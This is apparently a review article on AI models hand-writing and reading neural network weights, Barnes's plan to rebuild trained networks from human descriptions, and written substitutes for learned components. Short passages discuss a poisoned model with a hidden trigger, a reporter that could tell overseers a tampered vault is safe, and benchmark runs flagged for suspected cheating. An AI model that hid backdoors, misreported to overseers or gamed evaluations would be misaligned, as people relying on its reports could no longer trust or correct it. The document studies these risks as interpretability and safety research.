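To test whether the network could be translated back into a program, the researchers gave its weights and the rules of the game to Opus 5.5 and to a separate session of Astra, and asked each for an equivalent Python program. The instructions allowed the models to analyse the weights with code, but not to run the network or simulate the game. Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states that the researchers tried, and both averaged a score of 502.9 over 1,000 games, the same as the network. The two models also gave the same account of what the neurons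 do, and it matched the design that Astra had described when it wrote the weights.

These general-purpose models did better than TraDe, the decompiler that Thurnherr and Riesen trained specifically for Tracr's weights, but the models had far more help, including the game's source code. They also decompiled three weaker networks, which score 336, 14 and 1, and reproduced those networks' mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model that cannot write a strong Breakout network, decompiled Astra's network without error, so reading sparse, designed weights seems to be no harder than writing them.

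### Weak baselines and ordinary code

The gap between 517 and 25 makes the written network look better than it is. Goworek and colleagues warn that the MIT group's PPO baselines are probably weak, and cite a fine-tuned PPO network that scored 679.3 on MinAtar Breakout. The two set-ups may compute scores differently, so the numbers are not directly comparable, but a properly trained network may well beat Astra.

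Maier objects that the MIT experiments lacked the most obvious comparison, with the same strategy written as ordinary code. The Turing group made that comparison by changing the prompt to ask for a Python program. Every model's programs scored higher than its networks. Astra's networks scored between half and two-thirds as much as its programs, so code is the better choice for anyone who just wants a good Breakout player.

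The comparison also separates devising a strategy from encoding it in weights. Two models could work out how to play but could not yet put that strategy into a network. Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, wrote a Breakout program that scores 580, but its network scored only about 31. Kimi-K3.1-Pro, the strongest model with public weights in these tests, averaged 439 with code and scored between 19 and 68 with weights.

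### Digits

Breakout suits this method because a few rules are enough to play it well. Nobody knows a comparable set of rules for recognising handwriting, so Goworek and colleagues asked Astra for a network that classifies handwritten digits. They kept the same conditions and showed Astra none of the images.

| Method | Correct on 10,000 test images |
|---|---|
| Guessing | about 10% |
| Network written by Astra (average of three) | 49.6% |
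| Comparing each image with the average image of each digit | 82.0% |
| Training a network of the same shape | 96.7% |

Astra used the same design each time. Neurons in the first layer detected strokes, bars, the insides of loops and ink in particular regions. The second layer matched these detections against several hand-drawn variants of each digit. The networks recognised 74 to 86% of the 0s and 1s but only 17 to 23% of the 9s.

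When the researchers asked for a network that reads digits turned on their side, Astra did equally well (49.4%), whereas a network for upright digits scored 12% on the turned ones. Astra had therefore converted a general idea of what digits look like into working detectors, rather than memorising a classifier. The other two methods had an advantage because they saw the training images, but one of them involves only averaging and still beat Astra easily. The experiment is worth repeating on other tasks, because this was the only task of its kind in a three-day project and the models under study wrote most of the code.

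### Writing and revising in a loop

Astra's game networks came from a single attempt. Mehta and colleagues let an agent revise its weights many times and require that a person be able to understand each change. Their method, interpretable weight-space programming (iWSP), works like this on algorithmic and language tasks:

```
start with a small transformer and a description of the task
repeat 30 to 50 times:
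    write:     the agent writes code that sets the weights, without training
    evaluate:  a fixed program scores the network on 200 visible examples
    revise:    the agent reads the score and plans a change it can explain
audit:         a separate agent checks every saved network against the rules
test:          the researchers score the networks on unseen examples
```

The rules forbid training, pretrained weights and computing the answer outside the network. The software cannot fully enforce these rules because the agent's code could train the network unnoticed, so the audit checks for this. The researchers also altered the task data and reran the code that writes the weights. If the weights changed, the code must have used the data. The researchers excluded the few networks that failed the audit.

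Opus 5.5 solved all 13 algorithmic tasks. On average, it reached 99% accuracy on the visible examples within the first tenth of a run's iterations, then spent most of the run shrinking the network from about 3,400 parameters to about 200. The median size of its smallest networks with a perfect visible score was 166 parameters. The smaller models Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 could also write working networks, but their medians were 41,600 and 100,000 parameters.

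The agent mostly used algorithms that people already know. To find the greatest common divisor of two numbers, it chose a version of Euclid's method. Any number that divides both A and B also divides their difference, so replacing the pair (A, B) with (|A − B|, min(A, B)) leaves the greatest common divisor unchanged. Repeating the step eventually produces a zero, and the other number is the answer:

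(12, 8) → (4, 8) → (4, 4) → (0, 4) → (4, 0)

Each step takes three ReLU neurons, which could be relu(A − B), relu(B − A) and relu(A). The first two add up to |A − B|, and the third minus the first is min(A, B). The network repeats this block 1,000 times, exactly the number of steps the pair 999 and 1 requires. The test used only three-digit inputs, and the network could fail on larger numbers.

The agent wrote approximate rules for the four language tasks, which were classifying questions, judging sentiment, detecting paraphrases and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The best sentiment network has one neuron for each of 1,515 hand-written word patterns. An attention layer looks back for a negating word and flips any positive evidence that comes after it, and a final layer adds everything up. The language networks did better than always giving the most common answer on every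 task except paraphrase detection, but they stayed near 190,000 parameters, so a reader has far more to read than in the algorithmic networks.

### Rebuilding a network from 200 words

Mehta and colleagues tested whether a short description captures a network's design. Opus 5.5 described the best network for each task in at most 200 words. A fresh session received only this description and the task, and built a network from them. The rebuilt networks were all perfect on the algorithmic tasks and lost an average of about 1.4 percentage points on the language tasks.

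The perfect scores prove little, because Opus can solve the algorithmic tasks without a description. The researchers therefore ran a control in which the session received no description, and compared the results with the original networks in other ways:

| | With the description | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Size relative to the original (algorithmic tasks) | 1.74 times | 2,043 times |
| Correlation with the original's predictions (language tasks) | 0.74 | 0.51 |

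The descriptions clearly carry information about the particular network beyond what the task implies, but on the language tasks much of the agreement comes from the task alone. The measures also compare whole networks, and two networks can match in size and output while their neurons compute different things.

### Predicting responses in the visual cortex

The same researchers applied iWSP to neuroscience, where models are often meant to explain which image features a brain area responds to. The agent, here using Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, wrote a network that turns an image into fewer than 10,000 features. A standard statistical method then fitted the last layer, a weighted sum of these features, to brain scans of people looking at pictures.

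Most of the improvement over 600 iterations came in the first nine, when the agents reconstructed the classical account of early vision, in which filters detect edges at different scales and orientations, and each filter's response is adjusted for the activity around it. The final program has 865 lines and 14 kinds of computation. Some later additions classify shading into shapes such as pits and ridges, or measure how sharply contours bend.

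The researchers froze the features and tested them on a separate collection of brain scans. In early visual areas, the correlation between predicted and actual responses was 0.443, compared with 0.400 for the best of seven older interpretable models. In higher areas, it was 0.317, compared with 0.256 for the best of the seven and 0.283 for all of them combined. Mehta and colleagues acknowledge that trained deep networks are the most accurate models of the visual cortex.

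In a rebuilding test, the new models matched the original less fully here than on the algorithmic tasks. Fresh sessions given a 185-word summary produced models with a correlation of 0.451 on the first collection of scans, compared with 0.488 for the original.

### Scores across many tasks

Most of these results come from one or two language models and a handful of tasks. Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi (2026), in *WeightBench*, tested five models on up to 42 tasks. Six of the tasks involve writing, such as producing a Breakout or Go player from zero weights. The score for each task is a product:

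score = gain × e^(−2.23 × damage) × (1 − 0.1 × edit size) × (1 − 0.1 × computation)

All four quantities run from 0 to 1. Gain measures success at the task, and damage measures how much the network's other abilities decline. Because the terms multiply, an edit with no gain scores zero regardless of the other three quantities. Edit size counts as zero for a network written from scratch.

| Model | Writing | Reading | Spotting impossible edits | Compressing |
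|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-sol | 0.863 | 0.928 | 0.260 | 0.220 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.829 | 0.744 | 0.492 | 0.207 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.569 | 0.656 | 0.500 | 0.225 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.369 | 0.671 | 0.491 | 0.177 |
| DeepSeek v4-flash | 0.000 | 0.470 | 0.181 | 0.238 |

The models' scores varied more on writing than on any other skill. The best two scored well on it, but none of the five could reliably tell an impossible edit from a difficult one. The Claude models scored about 0.5 at telling them apart, no better than guessing. On a fifth group of tasks, repairing networks, no model came close to a repair of a language model fitted by gradient descent.

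The rankings are less certain than the three-decimal scores imply, because each model attempted each task only once or twice. An automatic monitor also gave zero to any run it flagged for suspected cheating, including 11 of Opus's 77 runs, and nobody has reviewed the flagged runs yet. Marasini and colleagues therefore treat all the scores as lower bounds.

### Choosing the architecture as well

The experiments described so far gave the language model a network to fill in or adapt. Engineers favour transformers partly because they train well, but this is no advantage if nobody will train the network. In *Weight-Space Programming Doesn't Need Transformers*, Ok and Lee (2026) let three language models choose their own network design for answering multiple-choice science questions, showing each model only ten example questions.

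All three abandoned the transformer. They wrote down facts as plain sentences and turned each one into a row of a table, which a fixed procedure then searched. In its simplest form, the procedure scores an answer option by its best supporting fact:

score = largest value, over all facts, of (match with the question) × (match with the option)

A fact counts only if it matches both the question and the answer option. One test question asks which adaptation helps a bird fly. Opus 5.5's table contains the sentence "Hollow bones make birds light so they can fly", which shares "bird" and "fly" with the question and "hollow" and "bones" with the right option. If every word had equal weight, the score would be 2 × 2 = 4. The table gives rarer concepts more weight, and the right option's best fact scores 70. The best facts for the wrong options score between 13 and 22.

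| Model | Labelled questions used | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Small transformer, trained from scratch | 3,358 | 29.8% |
| Small transformer, written by Opus 5.5 | 10 | 36.1% |
| Fact table by Opus 5.5, first version | 10 | 50.8% |
| Fact table by Opus 5.5, fifth version | 10 | 54.4% |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, pretrained and then fine-tuned | 3,358 | 82.1% |

The table is easy to inspect and correct. Using only the best fact for each option gives 49.1%, nearly as good as the full first version, so most answers trace back to one sentence. Deleting a random line changes about one of the 3,530 test answers. Opus also put the same facts into a transformer, which did worse than an ordinary keyword search of the sentences. Ok and Lee suggest that facts stored in dense, overlapping form interfere with one another.

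Their comparison with training from scratch is uneven, though, because Opus already knew a great deal of science and wrote it into the table, whereas the small transformer had to learn everything from 3,358 questions. Qwen3.5-0.8B, which also had knowledge from earlier training, was far more accurate. Most people also wouldn't call a searchable table of sentences a neural network. Its success suggests that when a model has to write weights by hand and keep them traceable, it does best with something close to a database.

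### A new ability, or compiling by another name?

Takehi and colleagues describe Astra's skill as "well past what we'd expect from humans or conventional algorithms". They predict that language models will soon optimise network weights by reasoning about them, and critics replied within days.

Maier argues that writing a network this way amounts to compiling. Astra designs a program, such as "work out where the ball will land and move the paddle there", and translates it into weights. Maier accepts that this is a real capability but denies that it is evidence of understanding weights produced by training. The contents of the Breakout network and the drop in performance on digits both support his view.

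Language models have also written weights for tasks outside games. In *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller*, Oksanen (2026) had Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable write a 253-weight steering network from zero, with feedback from a simulator. The controllers steered a real tractor without human intervention, about as accurately as a standard steering rule. An evolutionary search that also started from zero found no working controller, so the models' knowledge helped. But the networks they wrote had a structure that control engineers have long used. Oksanen also describes a study by Sato and colleagues in which Opus 5.5 wrote networks to solve differential equations. The networks were exact only where the model had built in a known solution.

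Another objection is to how the MIT group presented its experiments. Honnibal (2026), in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post*, points out that the experiments used several different techniques. Astra read the raw numbers without tools in only three experiments, all on small networks. Every experiment on a language model relied on Python, and for the Qwen repair Astra could also run the model. Honnibal thinks success with separate techniques doesn't show that Astra has one deep ability. Willison (2026), in *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too*, also treats work with and without tools as separate topics.

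When the MIT group showed Astra the weights of networks trained on four simple games, Astra named each game correctly. Goedecke thinks a good human researcher could do the same (*LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, 2026). Each network has 17,253 weights, and 16,000 of them connect the first layer to inputs that each represent one labelled kind of object in one square of the game's grid. Three lines of Python can plot these weights as heatmaps, in which Breakout's paddle appears as a row along the bottom.

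Goworek and colleagues tested the limits of this reading on networks they trained on games of their own. Astra consistently recovered the layout but missed most of the mechanics. For instance, it recognised Whac-A-Mole from the arrangement of the holes, but thought the player collects a mole by stepping on it, when the game requires a separate action. In all ten runs of another test, it identified which of two small language models the researchers had poisoned during training, but it never found the phrase that triggers the bad behaviour. By contrast, Astra decompiled written networks without errors, although it could use Python for that task and could not use code in these tests.

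"Compiling" describes the results of this ability well but leaves out part of the skill. Tracr uses fixed rules to translate a program written in RASP. Astra starts from a description and the game's code, chooses a strategy and assigns each neuron a function. Opus 5 had an excellent program for Breakout but couldn't express it as a network, so having a good strategy is not enough. Translating a strategy into weights is therefore a new ability for language models, even if a person could have written the resulting programs. The stronger claim, that models can optimise weights where nobody has a program, would need a success on something like the digit task.

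Nobody outside the companies knows where the ability came from. Fazl Barez, an Oxford researcher quoted in Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another's brains*, thinks it probably emerged because Astra's training included earlier experiments by people. Goworek and colleagues suspect that reinforcement learning on coding tasks contributed. They found that Astra divides text into tokens exactly as two earlier OpenAI models do. This suggests that Astra was further trained from the same base model, though a company could also train a new model with the old vocabulary.

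## The proposal to rebuild a trained model from described parts

Nobody has a good design for setting a network's weights by hand for tasks such as reading handwritten digits, yet trained networks do these tasks well. A trained network must therefore contain some good way of telling digits apart. Barnes (2021), in *Reverse-engineering using interpretability*, proposed taking the design from such a network. People would describe what its parts do, change what they don't like in the description, and build a second network to match. The proposal was a sketch for discussion and included no experiments.

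### From edges to cars

The full scheme has six steps:

1. Train a large network in the ordinary way. Barnes calls it "untrusted", because nobody knows what it has learned.
2. Use interpretability tools, automated where possible, to describe what each component computes.
3. Change the description wherever the network does something undesirable.
4. Collect examples of people carrying out each item in the description, and train a small model to imitate them on that item.
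5. Connect the small models in the arrangement that the description gives.
6. Train one network to reproduce what the whole assembly does, which is called distillation.

Suppose that the untrusted network finds cars in photographs. Its lowest components detect edges, so people mark whether small regions of images contain an edge, and a small model learns from their answers. Higher components detect windows, wheels and car bodies, and one above those detects cars. The people who label examples for the car component see only the reported locations of windows, wheels and bodies, not the photograph, and from these they say where a car is likely to be. The small model that imitates them works from the same information, so it cannot use the road beneath a car as a cue.

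If the original network treated a road as evidence of a car, that association should appear in the description and can be deleted in step 3. Barnes has more serious corrections in mind, such as removing any part that reasons about the network's human supervisors.

Barnes also gives a deliberately crude version that uses existing models. CLIP, a model that matches images with text, replaces every neuron in an early layer of an image network and answers whether that neuron's feature is present. The language model GPT-3 replaces every later neuron and takes the answers from the layer below as input. Barnes says this wouldn't work as stated because interpretability tools cannot yet describe all the neurons, both models would need further training for such an unusual task, and the cost would be enormous. Yes-or-no answers also leave out the position of each feature, so the car component would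 receive the information that there were wheels somewhere but not that they were under the body.

### Microscope AI and imitative amplification

Barnes presents the scheme partly as a way to put Microscope AI into practice. In Microscope AI, people train a network to predict data, inspect it to find out what it has learned, and use that knowledge to make their own decisions, while the network itself never acts. Hubinger (2019) illustrates the idea with translation in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, which gives his own understanding of Olah's position. A microscope would give people the knowledge of languages that Google Translate has learned, rather than translations.

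Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, adds the condition that the inspectors must confirm that the network only predicts, and does not search for actions that achieve some goal. He doubts that prediction and search are easy to separate, because a network that predicts what a person will do may have to search for the best action for that person. Microscope AI also needs a person to make every decision, which is practical for a few important choices but not for thousands of small ones. Olah himself thought microscope AI unlikely to compete with systems that act.

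Barnes's scheme avoids this problem by turning the knowledge back into a network that runs on its own. But much of a microscope's safety comes from the fact that it doesn't act, so the rebuilt network needs a separate safety argument.

The scheme also resembles imitative amplification, a way of training a model to answer questions that are too hard for one person. If M is the model, Amp(M) is a person answering a question with M's help. M learns to imitate Amp(M), which makes it a better assistant, and then learns to imitate the improved Amp(M). With perfect imitation, the process would approach an enormous tree of people who pass parts of each question down to one another. Hubinger points out that the process can solve a hard problem only if people can break it into easier ones, which may not be possible when the solution depends on a flash of insight.

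In Barnes's scheme, gradient descent has already found a way to break the problem up. The untrusted network looks for wheels, so nobody has to think of doing that. People only have to recognise what each part does and be able to do it themselves.

### Why a mistake should cost accuracy

When people inspect a trained network and then deploy it, the network keeps any behavior their description missed. Suppose they label a component "wheels", but it also responds to a rare sticker that appeared in none of the images they looked at. The deployed network will still respond to the sticker, whereas a rebuilt network will not, because its wheel component learned from wheels that people marked. If the extra response was useful, the rebuilt network will perform worse, which its makers can discover by testing it. Barnes concludes that errors of interpretation should cause "performance issues rather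 than safety issues".

The argument works for unwanted behaviour that the description leaves out, since behaviour that nobody describes cannot enter the new network. It works less well where safety depends on the network performing well. A driving system that lost the ability to see cyclists at dusk would be less accurate and more dangerous, but its average score might hardly change. A correct description can also carry dangerous behaviour into the new network if people approve every line without noticing what the lines do together. Barnes recognises this risk where the described parts are very small.

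### Trusting the imitators

Barnes also explicitly assumes that if people can label any example from some collection, a small model can learn to imitate them perfectly on that collection. Real models only come close, and errors build up when many of them work in a chain. If an answer depends on ten components that are each right 95% of the time, and their errors are independent, all ten will be right on only about 60% of inputs (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60).

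The assumption covers only inputs like the ones that people labelled. In the assembled network, a component gets its inputs from other models, which make mistakes that people would not. A car component trained on accurate lists of wheels may receive a list that includes a dinner plate mistaken for a wheel, and its training does not guarantee what it will do. The makers could collect labels for such cases too, but each time they retrained a lower component, the inputs to the higher ones would change again.

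Distilling the assembly requires the same trust again. The assembly is readable, but the network that replaces it is trained by gradient descent, and nothing forces its internal parts to match the description. When Lindner and colleagues compressed their compiled sorting network, it kept giving the right answers, but one of its variables changed form. Barnes suggests keeping the assembly so that people can run it on any input they want to check. This is a good safeguard for occasional checks, but anyone who wanted assurance about every answer would have to run the assembly every time, so distilling it would save nothing.

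### How complete the description has to be

Someone inspecting a network for a particular danger can ignore most of it, but a rebuilt model will lack whatever the description omits. Barnes acknowledges that rebuilding may therefore require more from interpretability than inspection does.

Researchers disagree about whether they will ever have such complete descriptions. In Hubinger's account, Olah was optimistic and imagined a kind of reverse compilation that turns a network into code. The code would perhaps be as long as the Linux kernel, but people could still understand it, and it would match what the network really does. Steiner (2022), in *Take 1*, argued that any safety plan that depends on converting networks into detailed pseudocode should have very modest aims. The sceptical opening statement in *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* argued that the explanations researchers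 had at the time failed to account for much of what models could do. A network rebuilt from those explanations under Barnes's scheme would lack the abilities they left unexplained.

Expectations have since become more modest. Introducing a 2025 interview with Neel Nanda, who runs Google DeepMind's interpretability team, Wiblin suggests that picking up 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time should help people "muddle through" when combined with other techniques. That might be enough to notice that a model is planning something, but a model rebuilt from those concepts would have gaps in the middle of its chains of computation.

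### Rebuilding some parts and leaving others

Barnes suggests several compromises for this reason. The simplest is to decide separately for each part whether to rebuild it. If people cannot work out what a part does but think it is probably safe, they can leave it as it is. They give up some assurance about that part to keep the model's performance.

The work can also proceed in rounds:

```
repeat:
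    describe the parts that people can understand
    build replacements for those parts
    put the replacements into the network
    retrain the network with them in place
```

Retraining lets the rest of the network adjust to the replacements and may recover some of the lost performance. It might also make the remaining parts easier to interpret in the next round. Barnes doesn't specify whether the replacements should stay fixed while the rest trains. If they can change, gradient descent may move them away from their descriptions. Keeping them fixed prevents this, but the parts around them, including those that supply their inputs, can still change.

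A third compromise is to give a rebuilt component some help from a small, unexplained network, with a penalty that discourages it from relying on that help. One way to write this, with f for the part that works from the described inputs and g for the unexplained addition, is

output = f(described inputs) + g(everything else)

loss = (output − human label)² + λ · g²

A large λ forces the component to rely almost entirely on its described inputs, while a small λ prioritizes accuracy. People can then examine what g has learned and perhaps find a pattern they can describe and move into f.

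The penalty limits how large g is but not how much information it carries, and a later component can amplify a tiny signal until it has a large effect. All of these compromises also weaken the original safety argument, since an unwanted behaviour could survive in whatever people leave unexplained.

### Labels and computing power

Even with good descriptions, the full scheme would require many human judgements. If each component needs 1,000 labelled examples, a single layer of 500 neurons needs half a million. Barnes proposes to reduce this number by training one general imitator on descriptions paired with examples of a person carrying them out. The imitator could then take on new components from their descriptions alone. This is harder than imitating a component from labelled examples, because the model must follow instructions that nobody has demonstrated.

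The rebuilding tests by Mehta and colleagues came fairly close to such a general imitator, since a language model built whole networks from short descriptions. But an AI agent had written the original networks following a readable plan, so there was less that a description could leave out.

The assembled model needs more computation than the original because an entire network replaces each neuron. Distillation should produce a final model that needs about as much computation to run as the original, but the makers still have to train and run the large assembly first. Where a formula can do a component's job, they could write the formula down instead of training and running a network.

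### Concepts that people lack

More labels would not help if people have no concept for what a component computes. Researchers call this problem ontology mismatch. An ontology is the set of things and properties that a person or model uses to describe the world. Barnes refers to an analysis of the problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021).

In one thought experiment, an AI system protects a diamond in a vault. The system's predictor forecasts what the camera will show after any sequence of actions. The owner might think of the diamond as "inside the vault", "in a robber's pack" or "out of the country", while the predictor might record what is at every point in space. This mismatch is harmless, since a short program could search the points for the diamond and report which of the owner's categories applies.

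If nobody can write that program, people have to train a "reporter" to answer questions from the predictor's internal state. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that such training might produce. A direct translator reports what the predictor's internal state represents, while a human simulator reports what a person would believe after watching the video. If the training examples are simple enough for people to judge correctly, the two give identical answers and have the same loss, so training may produce either one. Their answers differ only when someone has tampered with the camera in a way that people cannot see. The direct translator then reports that the diamond is gone, and the human simulator reports that it is safe.

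Barnes's scheme meets the same difficulty one component at a time. A component in the predictor might respond to tampering through some pattern for which people have no word. People might give it the nearest familiar label, such as "the diamond looks safe", and train the replacement on human judgements. The replacement would then judge by appearances, as a human simulator does, and the network would lose its knowledge of the tampering, making it less safe as well as less accurate. If they instead described the component's arithmetic exactly and copied it, the new network would perform as well as the old one, but nobody would know whether its answers came from honest reporting or from something else.

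How often this would happen depends on how networks change as they improve. According to Hubinger, Olah expected in 2019 that networks' concepts would become clearer up to about human-level ability, then stay clear but become "quite alien". Olah's evidence for the initial increase in clarity was that InceptionV1 is easier to interpret than AlexNet, an older and weaker image network, but the claim about networks beyond human level was a forecast.

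People can sometimes learn an unfamiliar concept. In *Constructability*, Segerie and Gédéon cite research that extracted chess concepts from AlphaZero, a program stronger than any human player, and taught them to grandmasters. If grandmasters can learn such a concept, they could also label examples of it. But chess has fixed rules and a clear winner, which makes it easy to test whether a pupil has understood. Few of the concepts in a large language model would be as easy to test.

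### Related proposals

Three other proposals aim to let people choose what a network contains. *A Naive Proposal for Constructing Interpretable AI* proposes training neurons to match labels. Segerie and Gédéon propose having AI write most of the system as ordinary code. *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, a 2026 essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, suggests controlling what a network learns from each training example.

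| Proposal | Where the design comes from | How it gets into the system | What stays unspecified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barnes | A trained network, with corrections by people | Small models imitate people | Any parts left as they were |
| *A Naive Proposal* | Labels that a language model gives to neurons | Neurons train to match their labels | Extra, unlabelled neurons |
| Segerie and Gédéon | A written plan of how concepts fit together | Code and very small networks | The inside of each small network |
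| Goodfire | Features found in a network | A filter on what training teaches | Most of the network |

*A Naive Proposal* builds on OpenAI's finding that a language model can label a neuron and then use the label to predict how the neuron will respond to an input. Starting with the first layer, a language model would label every neuron, and training would push each neuron towards the response predicted from its label. The layer would then be frozen while the later layers trained on the original task, before the process repeated on the next layer. This method needs no human labels, and the later layers can adapt to whatever the earlier ones have lost. But people don't choose what each neuron does, and a language model that sees only a few examples of a neuron's activity may choose a bad label. The proposal, in its own words "extremely speculative", would allow some unlabelled neurons to make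 up for lost performance, which would at least confine anything hard to interpret to a known part of the network. One reader objected that a label can predict when a neuron responds without explaining how the neuron computes its response.

Goodfire specifies much less and explicitly rejects writing networks by hand. The essay places its approach, "intentional design", between accepting any algorithm that gives the right outputs and writing out the whole program. Its example is a training text that does mathematics in the style of a pirate, from which a network would learn both the mathematics and the style. To separate them, Goodfire uses a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into many features, each with its own direction, which other tools can then label. The effect of the text on each feature is

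effect = average over tokens of [activation × (feature direction · gradient)]

The product in round brackets measures how far the gradient points along the feature's direction. A developer could then keep the changes for mathematics and reject those for pirate speech.

Simply deleting the pirate directions from the gradient fails, because the network learns another way to represent what the data still reward. Goodfire therefore follows the principle of "not fighting backprop" (backpropagation is the procedure that computes the gradient). In the iterative version of Barnes's scheme, retraining could likewise bring back a behaviour that someone had removed from the description. Goodfire says its methods can so far encourage or block fairly simple behaviours and rewire small circuits. It has not yet reached its long-term goal of specifying complex computations.

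Segerie and Gédéon's proposal comes closest to full specification. Language models would build a system as readable code, one reviewed change at a time, with small networks only for tasks that code handles badly. They cite the chess program Stockfish, which gained more than 700 rating points while staying at about 14,000 lines of code, before it adopted a neural network in 2020. They acknowledge that this kind of programming worked poorly for Go and general image recognition, and say that their proposal depends on whether AI programmers can succeed where people did not. In Goworek and colleagues' Breakout experiments, every model's code outscored its networks, which is mildly encouraging, but Breakout is an easier problem than those two.

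The proposal's prototype recognised one category of flower, mostly daisies. Separate small networks detected petals, central disks, leaves and stems. A network with 25 parameters combined petals and disks into flower heads, and another of the same size combined flower heads, leaves and stems into a final answer. The system was right on 76% of a balanced test set, where guessing would get 50%. An ordinary network with about 1,000 parameters reached 92%, although the designed system had almost four times as many parameters. People also had to sort the image fragments for training by hand, because the AI models meant to do it were too unreliable.

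The prototype did better on a test of whether its parts were separate. Segerie and Gédéon replaced the petal detector with another they had trained from a different random start and on slightly different data. They retrained nothing else, and accuracy did not noticeably fall. The network that used the detector's output had evidently come to depend on whether there were petals rather than on the quirks of one detector. Barnes's assembly would need the same to be true of every part, across many more layers than the prototype had.

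## Experiments that replace learned parts with written ones

Barnes's scheme would have people rebuild every part of a network. Other researchers have written substitutes for only one kind of component and left the rest to training.

A substitute's score means little unless we also know how the network does with nothing in its place. If removing a component hardly matters, almost any substitute will look good. One way to allow for this is to ask how much of the lost performance the substitute brings back:

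share recovered = (score with substitute − score without the part) / (original score − score without the part)

A perfect substitute gets 1 and a useless one gets 0. The share can also be negative, since a wrong signal may do more damage than no signal.

### Curve detectors

InceptionV1 has a family of ten neurons that detect curves. They respond to curved lines and boundaries with a radius of about 60 pixels, each most strongly at a different orientation. Olah and colleagues found that their inputs come mainly from line detectors and simpler curve detectors in earlier layers. A 5×5 grid of weights connects a simple curve detector to a full one with the same orientation, and its large positive weights lie along the shape of the curve. The full detector therefore responds most strongly when the simpler ones detect short pieces of curve at several points along a longer curve.

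The simpler detectors have circuits of their own. Filters at the bottom respond to edges at particular angles. The network combines these into detectors for rough lines, those into detectors for cleaner lines and small curves, and those into the full detectors. The whole circuit has about 50,000 parameters, but most of them repeat a pattern. The ten full detectors use nearly the same weights turned to different angles, as do many of the neurons that feed them. Anyone who understands one orientation can therefore work out the others, which cuts the amount to understand by a factor of about 50.

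Olah and colleagues checked their description with a hand-written copy that follows these same steps. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) chose the copy's weights without consulting the trained ones, as described in *Curve Circuits*. Olah reports in *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs* that a small Python program set the weights of hundreds of neurons over five layers. The program could be small because it only had to apply a few rules at many angles.

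The researchers compared the two versions by showing both of them computer-generated curves. The hand-written neurons' responses approximated those of the trained neurons across a range of radii and orientations. But unlike the trained neurons, the hand-written ones don't handle changes in colour and texture, because the explanation behind them covers only shapes. Olah and colleagues had found many small weights in the trained circuit whose purpose they couldn't identify, and some of these may deal with colour and texture.

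Tests on generated curves cover only the behaviour that the explanation describes. A harder test is to put the artificial neurons into InceptionV1 and see whether it still recognises photographs. According to *200 COP in MI*, a list of open problems in interpretability, the researchers did this and "(mostly)" recovered the original performance. The list gives no figure, and "mostly" is hard to interpret without knowing how accurate the network is with the curve detectors disabled. InceptionV1 has about 10,000 neurons, so it might lose little accuracy without ten of them. The list also includes the open problem of how much performance hand-coded curve detectors could recover, especially if they handled colour.

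The experiment shows that people can understand a circuit of this size well enough to write a working one, but the researchers picked a favourable case. *Curve Detectors*, a companion article, describes these neurons as a modest step from edge filters, which most researchers already accept as meaningful. Curves are also easy to generate for tests. In his talk, Olah estimated that his team understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's neurons quite well. Most of these were presumably in the early layers, where he put coverage at about 80%. Nobody could explain the other 7,000 well enough to write their weights.

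### Attention by position

In language models, the simplest components to describe are attention heads that always attend to the same relative position. Such heads are common in translation models, where an encoder reads the original sentence and a decoder writes the translation. Both use self-attention to move information between their own tokens, and the decoder uses cross-attention to draw information from the encoder. In a small English–German model trained by You, Sun and Iyyer, both self-attention heads in the encoder's first layer mostly attended to positions within one or two tokens of the current one.

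If attention heads learn such simple patterns, designers could write the patterns in from the start. Two groups tried this in 2020. Both fixed only where a head attends, and trained the weights that determine what it copies from there. They trained each network with the fixed heads already in place, so the other components could adapt to them. This makes the test easier to pass than the curve detector experiment, which inserted a substitute into a finished network.

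*Fixed Encoder Self-Attention Patterns in Transformer-Based Machine Translation* (Raganato, Scherrer and Tiedemann, 2020) replaced seven of the eight attention heads in every encoder layer with fixed patterns that don't depend on the words. Three heads attend to the current, previous and next token, respectively. Two attend to the text further to the left and further to the right. The last two spread their attention over the whole sentence, one with more weight towards the end and the other with more towards the start. The head for the left-hand context skips the neighbouring token and gives each earlier position j a weight proportional to (j + 1)³. At position 4, for example, positions 0, 1 and 2 get weights of 1/36, 8/36 and 27/36.

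The researchers measured quality with BLEU, which scores a translation from 0 to 100 by how many short runs of words it shares with a human translation. They tried several amounts of training data:

| Translation | Training sentences | All eight heads learned | Seven fixed, one learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnamese to English | 133,000 | 26.15 | 29.16 |
| German to English | 159,000 | 30.86 | 32.95 |
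| German to English | 2.9 million | 30.99 | 30.61 |
| German to English | 11.5 million | 34.10 | 33.50 |

The fixed heads helped when data were scarce, presumably because the network didn't have to learn from a few examples that neighbouring words matter. With millions of sentences, the learned heads did slightly better. Raganato and colleagues conclude that fixing the heads does no harm even with abundant data. That is a fair summary, although the German-to-English score fell by 0.6.

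They also switched off one head at a time in the trained networks. In the full-size models, trained on 2.9 million sentences, removing the previous-word head lowered the BLEU score by about three points in each direction between English and German. Removing the current-word head made almost no difference. Removing the one learned head lowered the scores by 0.58 and 0.78 points, which suggests that the encoder needs at least one learned head.

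But when the researchers trained new networks with the eighth head fixed as well, the scores were 24.64 and 30.56, almost the same as the 24.63 and 30.61 with one learned head. The ablation had measured how much a finished network relied on its learned head, whereas networks trained without a learned head had learned to compensate for its absence.

BLEU may miss some of what that head does. Raganato and colleagues tested whether the German-to-English model scored the right translation of an ambiguous word above a wrong one. On one set of examples, it did so 83.4% of the time with its learned head and 81.6% with that head switched off. The gap was wider in a model with one decoder layer (79.3% against 76.1%), so a deeper decoder apparently makes up for part of the loss. They didn't run this test on the networks trained with eight fixed heads, which might have learned to make up for the rest.

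### The heads that have to find a word

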